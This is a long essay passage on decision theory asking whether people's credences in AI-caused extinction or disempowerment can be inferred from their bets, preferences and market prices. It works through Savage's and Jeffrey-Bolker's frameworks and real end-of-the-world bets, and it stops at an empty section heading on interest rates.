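The second person doesn't care what happens to their money if everyone dies, and they think the boom is three times as likely as the ordinary economy, so they pay 75 cents for the boom ticket. The first person pays the same. An observer could infer the three-to-one ratio from either person's bets, but not how likely either thinks extinction is. Baccelli amends the uniqueness claim in Savage's theorem accordingly. Even if null events were the only problem, choices would determine only the ratios between the probabilities of events that are not null. The second person's bets therefore reflect, at best, what they expect if humanity survives.

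The two people differ in other ways. The second may dread extinction and spend their life trying to prevent it, since someone can care about an event without caring about payments after it. Similarly, the devastated Mr Smith would gladly pay for a better surgeon. But neither of them can show this to an observer who offers only bets.

Savage did exclude the extreme case of someone who is indifferent to everything, because such a person's choices reveal nothing about their beliefs. His fifth postulate requires a person to prefer at least one prize to another. Baccelli thinks it would be too restrictive to require such a preference within every possible event, because a person could then not treat any possible event as null. Savage's own framework could not meet this stronger requirement either, because it has infinitely many states and each single state is null, much as a dart has zero chance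 of hitting one exact point.

Hypothetical preferences rank prospects whose probabilities are stipulated. They can show whether a null event is conatively null, meaning that the person does not care which prize they get if it happens. If the event is conatively null, these preferences do not determine its probability. In a later reappraisal of the whole problem, Baccelli sets null events aside because the solutions he discusses make no significant progress on them.

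Extinction may also be null for a reason unrelated to anyone's beliefs or desires. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, considers states in which only one consequence is available. Every act has that consequence, so the state counts as null before anyone makes a choice. If an observer lists "everyone is dead" as the only outcome under extinction, no behaviour could show that a person takes extinction seriously.

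Distinguishing between kinds of extinction helps a little. Suppose someone would pay to seal nuclear waste that could leak only if nobody were left to tend it, because they want to protect any animals that outlived us. Their willingness to pay shows that they prefer one kind of extinction to another and give extinction a probability above zero, but an observer can't infer that probability from the payment alone.

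Many economists would reply that a probability that makes no difference to choice can safely be left open. That is correct for bets made by someone who maximises expected utility. Schipper shows that it is false for some other people. Suppose someone cannot settle on a single set of probabilities, and judges each act by the lowest expected value it has under any of the sets they consider. Decision theorists call this rule maxmin expected utility. In the following table the payoffs and probabilities are Schipper's, and the names of the states are added for illustration. The person hesitates between giving each state a probability of 1/3 and giving the three states 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4:

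| | AI boom | Ordinary economy | Extinction | Expected value, first set | Expected value, second set | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 132 | 0 | −36 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| Act B | 36 | 60 | −36 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

The person chooses A. Suppose we leave out the extinction column, where the two acts end equally badly, and rescale the other probabilities to 1/2 and 1/2 in the first set and 1/3 and 2/3 in the second. The expected values of A are then 66 and 44, and those of B are 48 and 52. B now has the better worst case, so the person would choose B. For someone who follows this rule, the probability of extinction can therefore affect a choice between ordinary investments, even though both are equally useless if extinction comes.

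### Dejection

If his wife died, the downhearted Mr Smith would carry on with his life but enjoy everything less, so a prize would be worth half as much to him as it would if she lived. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so a $100 ticket on her survival is worth 50 to him and one on her death is worth 25. An observer who follows Savage would treat the ratio of these values as a ratio of probabilities, and would infer that Mr Smith's probability for her death is 25/(50 + 25), or 1/3, instead of 1/2.

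The husband also satisfies every postulate, and his bets match those of a man who values money equally whether his wife lives or dies and has a credence of 1/3 that she will die. From his bets, his wife would wrongly conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two in three, when he thinks it is even, and she might agree to the operation because of it.

Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, confirms that watching how a person's bets respond to news would not expose a mistake of this kind. Suppose a scan gives a result that is twice as likely if Mrs Smith is going to die. Mr Smith's credence in her death rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the observer's estimate of that credence rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The observer therefore expects him to be indifferent between the two tickets, and he is, because the ticket on her death is now worth 2/3 × 50 to him and the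 ticket on her survival is worth 1/3 × 100.

Disempowerment could resemble this case. Imagine that AI systems run everything, while people live on and keep their property but enjoy whatever they buy half as much, because they no longer have a say in anything important. Someone with a credence of 1/2 in that future would pay 33 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it arrives. In general, if their credence is c and a dollar is worth k times as much to them under disempowerment as otherwise, the most they would pay is

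price = c·k / (c·k + 1 − c)

With a credence of 1/2, the price is 33 cents when k is 0.5, 9 cents when k is 0.1 and about 1 cent when k is 0.01. For any credence short of certainty, the price approaches zero as k does, and dejection turns into devastation. The price can also overstate the credence. If people without power had to buy protection or favours, money might be worth twice as much to them, and the same person would pay 67 cents.

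As with illness, a loss of control that made life worse by a fixed amount would not distort the bet, because k would be 1 and the price would be the correct 50 cents. So knowing that someone thinks disempowerment would be terrible doesn't tell us whether their bets are misleading, or in which direction.

### Savage's reply: describe the outcomes more fully

Savage answered that Aumann had misdescribed the prizes. Mr Smith can win either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". These are different outcomes, so they need not be worth the same, and each can have a fixed utility. The cautious husband no longer looks inconsistent, because his two $100 tickets offer different prizes. The ascetic no longer prefers less of the same thing, because winning $100 as a widower is a different outcome from winning it as a husband.

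Baccelli's first objection is that the new outcomes create impossible acts. Savage's theory needs preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including acts that assign "$50 and the operation has succeeded" to the state in which the operation fails. With two states and two sums of money, $0 and $50, there are four redescribed outcomes and sixteen acts. Only four of these acts make sense, and none of them gives the same outcome in both states. Schipper argues more generally that once the states fully describe what each action leads to, the set of all acts must contain incoherent ones. Aumann had complained to Savage about acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

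Savage was willing to consider acts that could never be carried out. He told Aumann that one could contemplate being hanged without any damage to one's health, a remark to which the subtitle of *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) alludes. The idea is that someone can have preferences about a situation without believing that it could arise. An observer could not learn such a preference from choices, because nobody can offer the option, though a person can easily say that being hanged would be tolerable if it did no harm.

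Measuring a credence in extinction by Savage's method, with the outcomes "humans flourish" and "humans are extinct", would require an impossible act, such as a ticket that delivers human flourishing if humans are extinct. Dropping such acts from the theory would defeat its purpose, because the theory needs them to measure belief. Savage's method compares two events by attaching the same pair of prizes to each. When every outcome includes its state, no prize is available in more than one state, so no such comparison is possible.

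Schipper considers three ways of handling incoherent acts and finds each unsatisfactory. The first is to keep only the states in which every consequence is available through some action. That would remove extinction from the theory, and so assume it is null without any evidence from behaviour. The second is to keep all the states but only the acts that make sense, which leaves much less evidence about belief. The third is to allow incoherent acts, since people do sign contradictory contracts and courts have to decide what they mean. But it is unclear how to offer someone a choice between incoherent acts or how to interpret the answer.

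Gilboa and colleagues argue that the problem comes from requiring states to resolve all uncertainty. They propose replacing states with "contingencies", which may leave some uncertainty unresolved but which an observer could, at least in principle, offer bets on. "The operation fails" is a contingency because anyone can offer a bet that pays $50 if it happens. The proposal restores the connection with observable choices, but it brings back prizes like "$50", whose worth to Mr Smith depends on what happens to his wife.

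Baccelli's second objection is that redescription rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Savage offered his postulates as conditions that a person's preferences might or might not meet. If an observer may split an outcome in two whenever a preference seems to violate them, no preference can count as a violation. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote MacCrimmon and Larsson, who objected in 1979 that the fourth postulate would become a tautology if people always redefined the outcomes to save it. Redescription would also eliminate the state-dependent utility that insurance economists rely on.

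The best defence is that people can tell legitimate distinctions between outcomes from excuses. The philosopher John Broome would treat two outcomes as distinct only when something about them could justify a preference for one over the other. James Dreier would require that the person actually have such a preference, and Philip Pettit that the outcomes differ in some property the person wants or wants to avoid. Mr Smith's case passes all three tests easily, so "$50" alone is a poor description of what he would have. Anyone would think it rational to prefer $50 with one's wife alive to $50 with one's wife dead, he does prefer it, and her being alive is the property he cares about.

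Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's test is the best of the three. Broome's allows an observer to credit people with reasons that are not their own, and Pettit's seems equivalent to Dreier's. They do not think any of the three repairs the main defects of redescription. One of these defects is that redescription saves a postulate only by leaving it no cases to apply to. They illustrate this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's house when the alternative is to stay away, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This violates the rule of consistent choice that an option chosen from a longer list should still be chosen from a shorter list that still includes it. If "tea where cocaine is on offer" is a different outcome from "tea", the shorter list is no longer part of the longer one. The rule is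 then satisfied only because it does not apply, and it does not help explain the choice. Similarly, Mr Smith satisfies Savage's postulates after redescription only because no two of his real options offer the same prize in different states.

Redescriptions are also often incomplete. In the Allais paradox, a person prefers 100 million francs for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same person prefers a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Expected utility theory does not allow both preferences. On the usual redescription, winning nothing is worse when one has turned down a certainty, because of the regret. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that this omits the regret the same person would feel after taking the 100 million if it turned out that the gamble would have paid 500 million. They find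 that a full theory that includes regret can keep the threatened postulate or reproduce Allais's pair of choices, but not both.

The descriptions of Mr Smith's outcomes are incomplete too, because they leave out how he got the money. "$100 and the operation has failed" could describe money he won by betting on his wife's death, which might make him disgusted with himself, or money he would have had anyway. People who bet on a catastrophe caused by AI might feel something similar. If the description must also include how the money was won, two acts that lead to the same state and the same sum may still have different outcomes.

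Other philosophers remain sympathetic to the strategy. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, note that Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* largely endorses it as a defence against the Allais paradox and Daniel Ellsberg's similar paradox. Replying to the two critics, Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple expected-utility rule, let utility depend on whatever the person cares about, and look for constraints on the utility function instead. Schwarz concedes that defining utility over material goods alone and revising the rule may be more convenient for some applications, and regrets that two such different projects are both called decision theory.

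This seems the right way to see the dispute. Someone deciding what to do should describe the outcomes as fully as their values require. The laboratory in the earlier example would have been foolish to treat "benefits" as the same outcome whether or not humans were still in control. But a full description does not help an observer infer the laboratory's credences from its choices. The observer would need a constraint of the kind Schwarz has in mind, such as how much less $50 would add to Mr Smith's life as a widower than as a husband. If it would add half as much, the observer can correct the apparent credence of 1/3 to the true 1/2, but the observer cannot learn that ratio from Mr Smith's bets alone.

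## Decision theory without a line between states and outcomes

Savage's method needs the same prize in different states, but full descriptions of outcomes rule that out. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey avoided this conflict by dropping the distinction between states and outcomes. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and proved the main theorems.

Savage's framework separates states, which people are uncertain about, from outcomes, which they value. "Humans are disempowered" fits badly into it because people who worry about disempowerment are uncertain whether it will happen and also assign a value to it. Jeffrey treats it as a proposition, a claim that can be true or false, and gives every proposition both a probability P and a desirability V. "Alignment is hard" and "the laboratory releases now" are propositions too, and the second is also an act, because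 an act is a proposition that somebody can make true.

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if the proposition were true. If X₁ to Xₙ are all the ways X could be true, and no two of them can be true together, then

V(X) = P(X₁ given X)·V(X₁) + … + P(Xₙ given X)·V(Xₙ)

"Doom" here means that humans permanently lose control of the future. Suppose that if doom happens, there is a 3/4 chance that people live on disempowered (desirability −4) and a 1/4 chance that they go extinct (desirability −20). All the figures here are invented. The desirability of doom is then 3/4 × (−4) + 1/4 × (−20) = −8. A proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of zero, so a proposition with positive desirability is good news and one with negative desirability is bad news.

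Disempowerment could go well or badly, so the −4 is another average. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the same point about one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. How much the swim is worth depends on the chance of getting cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on the chance of drowning. In this theory, no proposition has a worth independent of belief. The person's values stay fixed, but London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the framework to people who refine their values, which may suit futures that few have thought hard about.

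### What the theory gains and what it costs

In this theory, preferences are about news. Joyce (2000) explains in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that someone prefers X to Y if they would rather learn that X is true than that Y is. An observer can infer beliefs from such preferences without offering prizes. Suppose someone thinks it would be equally bad if AI or an engineered pandemic killed everyone, and gives both a desirability of −10. Their credence is 0.04 for AI, 0.02 for the pandemic, and 0.08 for a splendid future with a desirability of 20. The news that either AI kills everyone or the splendid future arrives is worth (0.04 × −10 + 0.08 × 20)/0.12, or 10. With the pandemic in place of AI, the news is worth (0.02 × −10 + 0.08 × 20)/0.10, or 14. They would rather hear the version with the pandemic, which shows that they think the pandemic is less likely.

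Bolker's impartiality axiom requires this test to give the same answer if any other proposition replaces the splendid future, as long as the replacement is better or worse than the two propositions being compared. Broome likens the axiom to Savage's fourth postulate, which concerns the size of the stakes. He finds it no better or worse than that postulate, because both make sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility.

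The test does not need a constant prize or an impossible act, because Jeffrey only joins propositions with "or", and each keeps the probability the person already gives it. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* quotes Jeffrey as saying the theory's principal virtue is that it makes "no use of the notion of a gamble". This is particularly helpful for extinction. Someone who would not care about any payment made after extinction can still rank extinction as terrible news, so their preferences still include it.

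Jeffrey's formula also allows for cases where the agent's choice influences events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit, who can ask how long they would probably live if they did. Similarly, the laboratory can use the probability of catastrophe given release.

But an act can be good news without being a good choice. Broome describes two people who think very much alike, each of whom must act nicely or nastily. If both are nice they get 5 each, and if both are nasty they get 1 each. If only one is nasty, that person gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by being nasty, whatever the other does. Yet Jeffrey's formula ranks being nice higher, because someone who acts nicely learns that the other person probably will too. Most people think this ranking is wrong, since neither person's act influences the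 other's. Causal decision theorists therefore evaluate acts by what they bring about.

Broome replies that the theory works well as an account of how good things are, even if it fails as a guide to action. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, agrees that it fails as a guide but argues that causal decision theory still needs the theory's account of belief and desire. The objection matters less here, because the aim is to find out what someone believes and values. A bigger problem for that aim is that nobody can choose between doom and survival as such, so an observer would have to learn most preferences of this kind by asking.

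Bolker's axioms also exclude any possible proposition with probability zero, which Mongin and Baccelli call unpalatable. Bolker answered that people can leave out whatever they think has no chance of being true. Someone certain that AI will never kill everyone would then leave that event out of their ranking. This makes them hard to compare with someone who fears it, because comparing people requires a common list of propositions.

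### The uniqueness theorem

Bolker also proved how much a person's ranking of propositions leaves open. With the desirability of the certain proposition set to zero, and apart from the choice of a unit for desirability, another probability and desirability fit the same ranking exactly when they have the form

P′(X) = P(X)·(1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X)/(1 + cV(X))

Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + cV(X) above zero for every proposition X.

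The product of probability and desirability stays the same because the factor 1 + cV(X) cancels. The new probability equals P(X) + c·P(X)·V(X). Both terms are additive over mutually exclusive propositions, so the new probability is too. The certain proposition keeps a probability of 1 because its desirability is zero. The new desirability increases with the old one, so the ranking of propositions is unchanged.

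Suppose doom has a probability of 0.2 and survival 0.8. Assume for now that every form of doom is worth −8 and every form of survival is worth 2. The probability-weighted average is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 2 = 0, as the theorem requires.

| | c = 0.05 | c = 0 | c = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of doom | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Desirability of doom | −13.3 | −8 | −2.7 |
| Probability of survival | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
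| Desirability of survival | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |

All three columns give the same ranking. Someone who gives doom a 12% chance and thinks it would be dreadful has the same preferences as someone who gives it a 60% chance and thinks it would be merely bad. In this simple case, c can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.125, so the probability of doom can be any number between 0 and 1.

A finer set of propositions narrows the range if it includes more extreme values. Let doom again consist of disempowerment and extinction, and divide survival into a flourishing future and one in which people muddle through:

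| Probability, with desirability in brackets | c = 0.04 | c = 0 | c = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.01 (−100) | 0.05 (−20) | 0.10 (−10) |
| Disempowerment | 0.126 (−4.8) | 0.15 (−4) | 0.18 (−3.3) |
| Muddling through | 0.70 (0) | 0.70 (0) | 0.70 (0) |
| Flourishing | 0.164 (9.8) | 0.10 (16) | 0.02 (80) |
| Doom (extinction or disempowerment) | 0.136 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The −20 for extinction now keeps c below 0.05, and the 16 for flourishing keeps it above −0.0625, so the probability of doom must lie between 0.12 and 0.30. Extinction itself can still have any probability from just above zero to about 0.11, and the ranking does not settle whether disempowerment is more likely than flourishing. But muddling through has a probability of 0.70 in every column, because it is neither good nor bad news. Relative to their size, probabilities can vary most for the propositions a person cares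 about most.

If the person also thought that some very unlikely futures would be worth 2,000 and others −2,000, without any change to the averages, c would have to lie between −0.0005 and 0.0005, and the probability of doom between 0.199 and 0.201. If desirability has no limit in either direction, c must be zero and the probability is unique. If it has a limit on even one side, c can vary and the probability is not unique. Broome notes that when only the upper limit is missing, desirability can always be transformed so that it has one, so the lack of an upper limit need not mean that anything is extremely good.

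Joyce thinks a reasonable person's desirabilities cannot be unlimited both above and below, because of a version of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which the prizes in a gamble grow so fast that its expected utility is infinite. Broome replies that constructing such a gamble requires assigning probabilities to prizes at will, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow. But he admits that it is unclear what is special about the preferences of someone with unlimited desirabilities, and he finds Jeffrey's own condition "intuitively opaque". The dispute may not matter much in practice, since very large finite desirabilities at both ends would make the probabilities nearly unique.

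### Demski's rotation

In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Abram Demski pictures the transformation as a rotation. He credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who built on a 2009 observation by Vladimir Nesov. Each proposition is an arrow on a graph, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its desirability as the vertical coordinate. Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows. An arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, so a person prefers arrows with greater slopes. Rotating all the arrows together preserves this preference order, provided they all still point to the right, but it changes the probabilities.

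In Demski's example, a traveller thinks Left World and Right World are equally likely and does not know which path they will take. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). Going left is better on average. Demski then rotates the graph by 30 degrees, which, after rescaling, is equivalent to setting c to about −0.58 in Bolker's formula. Going left is still better, but the traveller's path is now evidence about which world they are in. Right World has a probability of about 75% if they go left and 31% if they go right.

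One commenter could not see how such a correlation could arise. Demski granted that it was weird but called it a "counterintuitive fact" about the axioms, and said that axioms like Savage's rule it out only by "cheating". Another commenter asked whether the traveller's belief that the path and the world are unrelated should count as a constraint. That seems to be the best reply, because in this example only c = 0 respects the belief. But it requires taking a belief as given instead of inferring it from preferences.

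Other commenters doubted that the rotation shows probability and utility to be inseparable. One preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from conditions on coherent belief and brought in utility later. Another pointed out that any ranking can be written as a ratio of two numbers, and that calling the denominator "probability" does not make it a degree of belief. Demski later described much of the point as the more modest claim that an agent can have an expected value for everything without an underlying utility function. The rotation shows that a person's ranking of news fits many sets of credences, but the person may still have only one.

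### Two ways to make the probability unique

Someone might accept the spread of probabilities and say that the person's credence in doom is the whole range from 0.12 to 0.30. In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one reply describes the theory as having built-in imprecision. Joyce rejects the assumption that people hold only the beliefs their preferences force on them. If it were true, a person with milder desires could not hold as many beliefs, and a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could not consider anything unlikely.

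Joyce instead adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the person is in them. This ranking must obey the laws of comparative probability and agree with whatever the preferences settle. Together, the two rankings determine a unique probability. Often a single comparison is enough. Suppose the person in the finer example is exactly as confident in doom as in drawing a red ball from an urn in which 28 of the 100 balls are red. Drawing a red ball is neither good nor bad news, so its probability is 0.28 whatever c is. Then 0.2 × (1 − 8c) = 0.28, so c = −0.05 and the right-hand column of the table is correct.

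Joyce has to require separately that the confidence ranking obey the laws of probability, because preferences do not guarantee that it will. In the example, someone could think disempowerment more likely than flourishing, but avoiding disempowerment more likely than missing out on flourishing. These two judgements contradict each other, but neither conflicts with the person's preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object that adding this requirement abandons the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce accepts this, which is a large concession for anyone who hoped to learn people's beliefs without asking them.

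Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps to preferences but adds conditional propositions, such as "if humans lose control, they at least survive". In Bradley's theory, with the certain proposition again at zero,

V(if X then Y) = P(X) × [V(X and Y) − V(X)]

In the c = 0 column, this conditional is worth 0.2 × [−4 − (−8)] = 0.8. Suppose the person ranks it equal to some ordinary good news also worth 0.8. In the c = −0.05 column, the ordinary news would be worth 0.83 but the conditional only 0.67, so a person described by that column would prefer the ordinary news. Preferences about conditionals can therefore distinguish between columns that otherwise imply the same preferences.

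Savage's acts are conditionals of this kind ("if it rains, I get wet; if not, I stay dry"), so Bradley's theory covers both Savage's preferences and Jeffrey's. It gives a unique probability without assuming that any prize is worth the same in every state. But it needs propositions much like Ramsey's neutral events. It also cannot treat conditionals as ordinary propositions, because the philosopher David Lewis and others proved that Bradley's rule for belief in them would then lead to contradictions.

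Bradley's proof also assumes that for any two propositions, some circumstance would make the first exactly as desirable as the second. Joyce calls an assumption of this kind problematic, while Bradley regards it as a technical convenience that does not affect the result. The assumption is hard to accept for extinction, because some circumstance would have to make human extinction as desirable as human flourishing. A person who would be content for admirable AI successors to replace humanity might think of such a circumstance, but many people would say that none exists.

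### How much each framework leaves open

If utility can depend on the state, choices among Savage's acts determine probabilities and utilities much less precisely than Jeffrey's ranking does. With ten possible states, an observer of those choices can pick nine of the probabilities almost freely and adjust the utilities to match. In Jeffrey's theory, the observer can pick only the number c, however many propositions there are, and extreme desirabilities limit that choice.

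The difference arises because Jeffrey's ranking compares situations across states. In the earlier example, the laboratory assigned 80 to having delayed when alignment is hard and 100 to having released when it is easy. No choice between acts reveals which of these it would rather learn. Someone who observed only its choices could therefore attribute to it a credence of 0.1 in "hard" instead of 0.3, by raising the 80 to 240, cutting the 100 to about 78, and rescaling the other utilities to match. Jeffrey's ranking rules this out, because the new utilities reverse the laboratory's preference between learning that alignment is hard and it has delayed and learning that alignment is easy and it has released.

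Savage's framework fixes more about utility, since choices determine how differences in worth compare within any state that is not null. In Jeffrey's theory, these comparisons depend on c. Extinction is five times as bad as disempowerment when c is 0, 21 times as bad when c is 0.04 and three times as bad when c is −0.05. Changing c does not affect the order of all the propositions, the product of probability and desirability (up to a choice of unit), or the relative likelihood of equally desirable propositions. In the earlier comparison, AI remains twice as likely as a pandemic to kill everyone for any permitted value of c.

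Jeffrey's theory has no obvious counterpart to the economists' convention of treating utility as the same in every state, because nothing in the ranking makes one value of c the natural choice.

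## What bets and asset prices reveal about AI catastrophe

Prices are easier to observe than a person's ranking of news. Several people have bet their own money on whether AI will end the world, and investors trade bonds and shares whose value depends on how AI turns out. Economists have tried to infer the beliefs of bettors and investors from these transactions.

### Risk-neutral probabilities

A risk-neutral probability is the rate at which someone will bet money on an event. It equals the person's credence, weighted by what an extra dollar would be worth to them in that event, and rescaled so that the figures for all the states sum to one:

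q(s) = p(s)·w(s) / [p(s₁)·w(s₁) + … + p(sₙ)·w(sₙ)]

Here p(s) is the credence in state s, and w(s) is the marginal utility of money in that state, meaning how much one more dollar is worth there. Economists call q "risk-neutral probabilities" because a risk-neutral person who had credences q and valued a dollar equally in every state would accept the same small bets.

Suppose an investor has a credence of 0.2 that AI will displace them from their work and halve what they can spend. On Bernoulli's rule, an extra dollar is then worth twice as much to them:

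| | AI displaces the investor | Life goes on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Worth of an extra dollar | 2 | 1 |
| Credence times worth | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With a credence of 0.2 that AI will displace them, this investor pays 33 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does. If they expected AI to double their spending instead, a dollar would be worth half as much to them in that state, and with the same credence they would pay only 11 cents. A much more cautious investor with the same credence, for whom halved spending makes a dollar worth 16 times as much, would pay 80 cents for the ticket on displacement.

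Traders who disagree will trade until their risk-neutral probabilities match. Suppose a second investor in the same position has a credence of 0.5 in displacement, and so would pay 67 cents for the ticket. As this investor buys tickets from the first, each purchase leaves the buyer better off if displacement comes and worse off if it doesn't. The buyer therefore values the next ticket less, while the seller wants more for it. They stop at some price between 33 and 67 cents, although their credences are still 0.2 and 0.5. A market price can therefore equal every trader's risk-neutral probability without matching anyone's credence. Nau, who doubts that probabilities free of utility exist, treats the shared risk-neutral probability as more basic than credence.

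*When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1990) shows that de Finetti's argument about sure losses cannot close this gap, because risk-neutral probabilities also obey the rules of probability. The currency trader described earlier can quote one set of odds for bets in dollars and another for bets in yen without risking a sure loss in either currency, but at most one set can match the trader's beliefs.

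### Bets that pay in advance

An ordinary bet on extinction gives a risk-neutral probability of zero, because a dollar is worth nothing to a dead bettor. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying first in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects misaligned AI to destroy humanity. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so Yudkowsky would have to pay even if AI had disempowered the survivors.

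Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has made two bets of the same kind. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving PauseAI 10,000 euros on condition that Colbourn or Colbourn's heirs repay twice that amount, adjusted for inflation, if they are still alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a smaller bet with Colbourn on the terms that Yudkowsky accepted.

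| | Paid at the start | Owed if humans survive, before adjusting for inflation | Deadline | Real return to the optimist if paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | Start of 2030 | About 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Start of 2030 | At least 19% a year |

It is tempting to conclude that anyone who accepts the pessimist's side must think extinction at least as likely as not. To check, let p be the pessimist's credence that the world will end before the deadline. Let m be what a later dollar is worth to them, if the world survives, relative to a dollar now. For each dollar they receive, they must pay two later dollars with probability 1 − p. The bet is worth taking if

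1 ≥ 2 · m · (1 − p), or p ≥ 1 − 1/(2m)

If m is 1, the pessimist needs a credence p of at least 0.5. If they expect to be somewhat richer by the deadline, so that m is 0.75, a credence of 0.33 is enough. If m is 0.5, the required credence is zero, and even someone who thinks AI is perfectly safe loses nothing by accepting. Accepting the bet therefore shows only that m(1 − p) is at most 0.5, which again mixes value with belief.

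Even this limit says little about a person with access to ordinary financial markets. Suppose the pessimist can already save and borrow freely, and that a dollar saved now grows to R dollars, after inflation, by the deadline. They will save or borrow until moving one more dollar between now and then makes no difference to them. Savings are useless to them if the world ends, so at that point

1 = R · m · (1 − p)

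This means that m · (1 − p) equals 1/R. Putting that into the condition for the bet gives 1 ≥ 2/R, so a small bet benefits them only if R exceeds 2, which over 13 years requires a real return of about 5.5% a year. This condition doesn't depend on the credence p. Someone who expects doom has already responded by spending more and saving less, which makes a later dollar worth more to them if they survive, and this exactly offsets the lower chance of having to repay.

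The same reasoning applies to the optimist, who gains only if R is below 2. If both sides can save and borrow at the same rate, at most one of them benefits from the bet, however far apart their credences are. Caplan regarded the wager mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate the $100 would double without any bet.

Colbourn's reasons for betting fit this analysis well. In the discussion below Grilo's post, he put the chance of never having to repay at about 50%, because of doom, but he also expected his investments to more than double in value before the deadline. Someone with no fear of AI could expect the same returns and take the bet for that reason. Colbourn's main motives were to show that he was serious and to get money to PauseAI early, since he thought a donation now was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. For a person with that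 view, m is well below 0.5, and accepting the bet implies nothing about their credence in extinction.

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, argued that Colbourn would have done better to borrow the 10,000 euros and repay perhaps 15,000. Colbourn replied that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate, a debt grows by a factor of about 1.4 over the period of the bet, and even at 15% it grows by less than 1.7. The loan looks cheaper than the bet, but these lenders require collateral, which Colbourn worried about losing.

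Grilo's side of the bet reveals little about his beliefs either. He puts the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. But given the returns available elsewhere, the bet was worthwhile as long as he expected to receive at least 60% of the promised money. An observer could infer only that Grilo put the chance of not being paid, for any reason, at less than 40%. He expected to lose about 10% of the benefit, almost all of it for reasons unrelated to extinction. Colbourn could have reassured him by setting aside the money to repay the debt, but locking up 20,000 euros to receive 10,000 leaves a pessimist with less to spend before the catastrophe they expect.

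### Bets that both sides can collect

A pessimist can instead bet on something that would happen while people are still alive to settle the bet. Grilo's post links to a later $2,000 bet with the forecaster David Manheim on whether US unemployment in 2027 will stay below 8%. Bets on future AI capabilities or on whether governments will restrict AI work the same way. Such bets test particular steps in an argument for doom, and a good record on them is a reason to take someone's other forecasts more seriously.

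Such bets can still mislead if they pay out after the danger has passed. Suppose someone is considering a ticket that pays a dollar if governments sign a treaty to limit advanced AI, and that a referee will settle it only in 2040. Their credences, invented for illustration, are these:

| | Humans survive to 2040 | Humans go extinct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments sign the treaty | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
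| Governments do not sign | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

If a dollar is worth the same in both surviving cases, this person pays 0.28/0.70, or 40 cents, although their credence in the treaty is 0.30. The price is higher than their credence because only survivors can collect, and this person thinks survival is more likely with the treaty. A second person, who is certain that humans will survive and has a credence of 0.40 in the treaty, also pays 40 cents. The first thinks the treaty would raise the chance of survival from 60% to 93%, while the second thinks it would make no difference. Their bets don't reveal this disagreement, which is the one that matters for policy.

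Settling the bet as soon as governments sign, or at an early deadline, removes most of the distortion, because the winner can then spend the money whether or not catastrophe follows. The price would be close to 30 cents, but it would measure only how likely the treaty is, not how much good it would do.

### Why interest rates should rise

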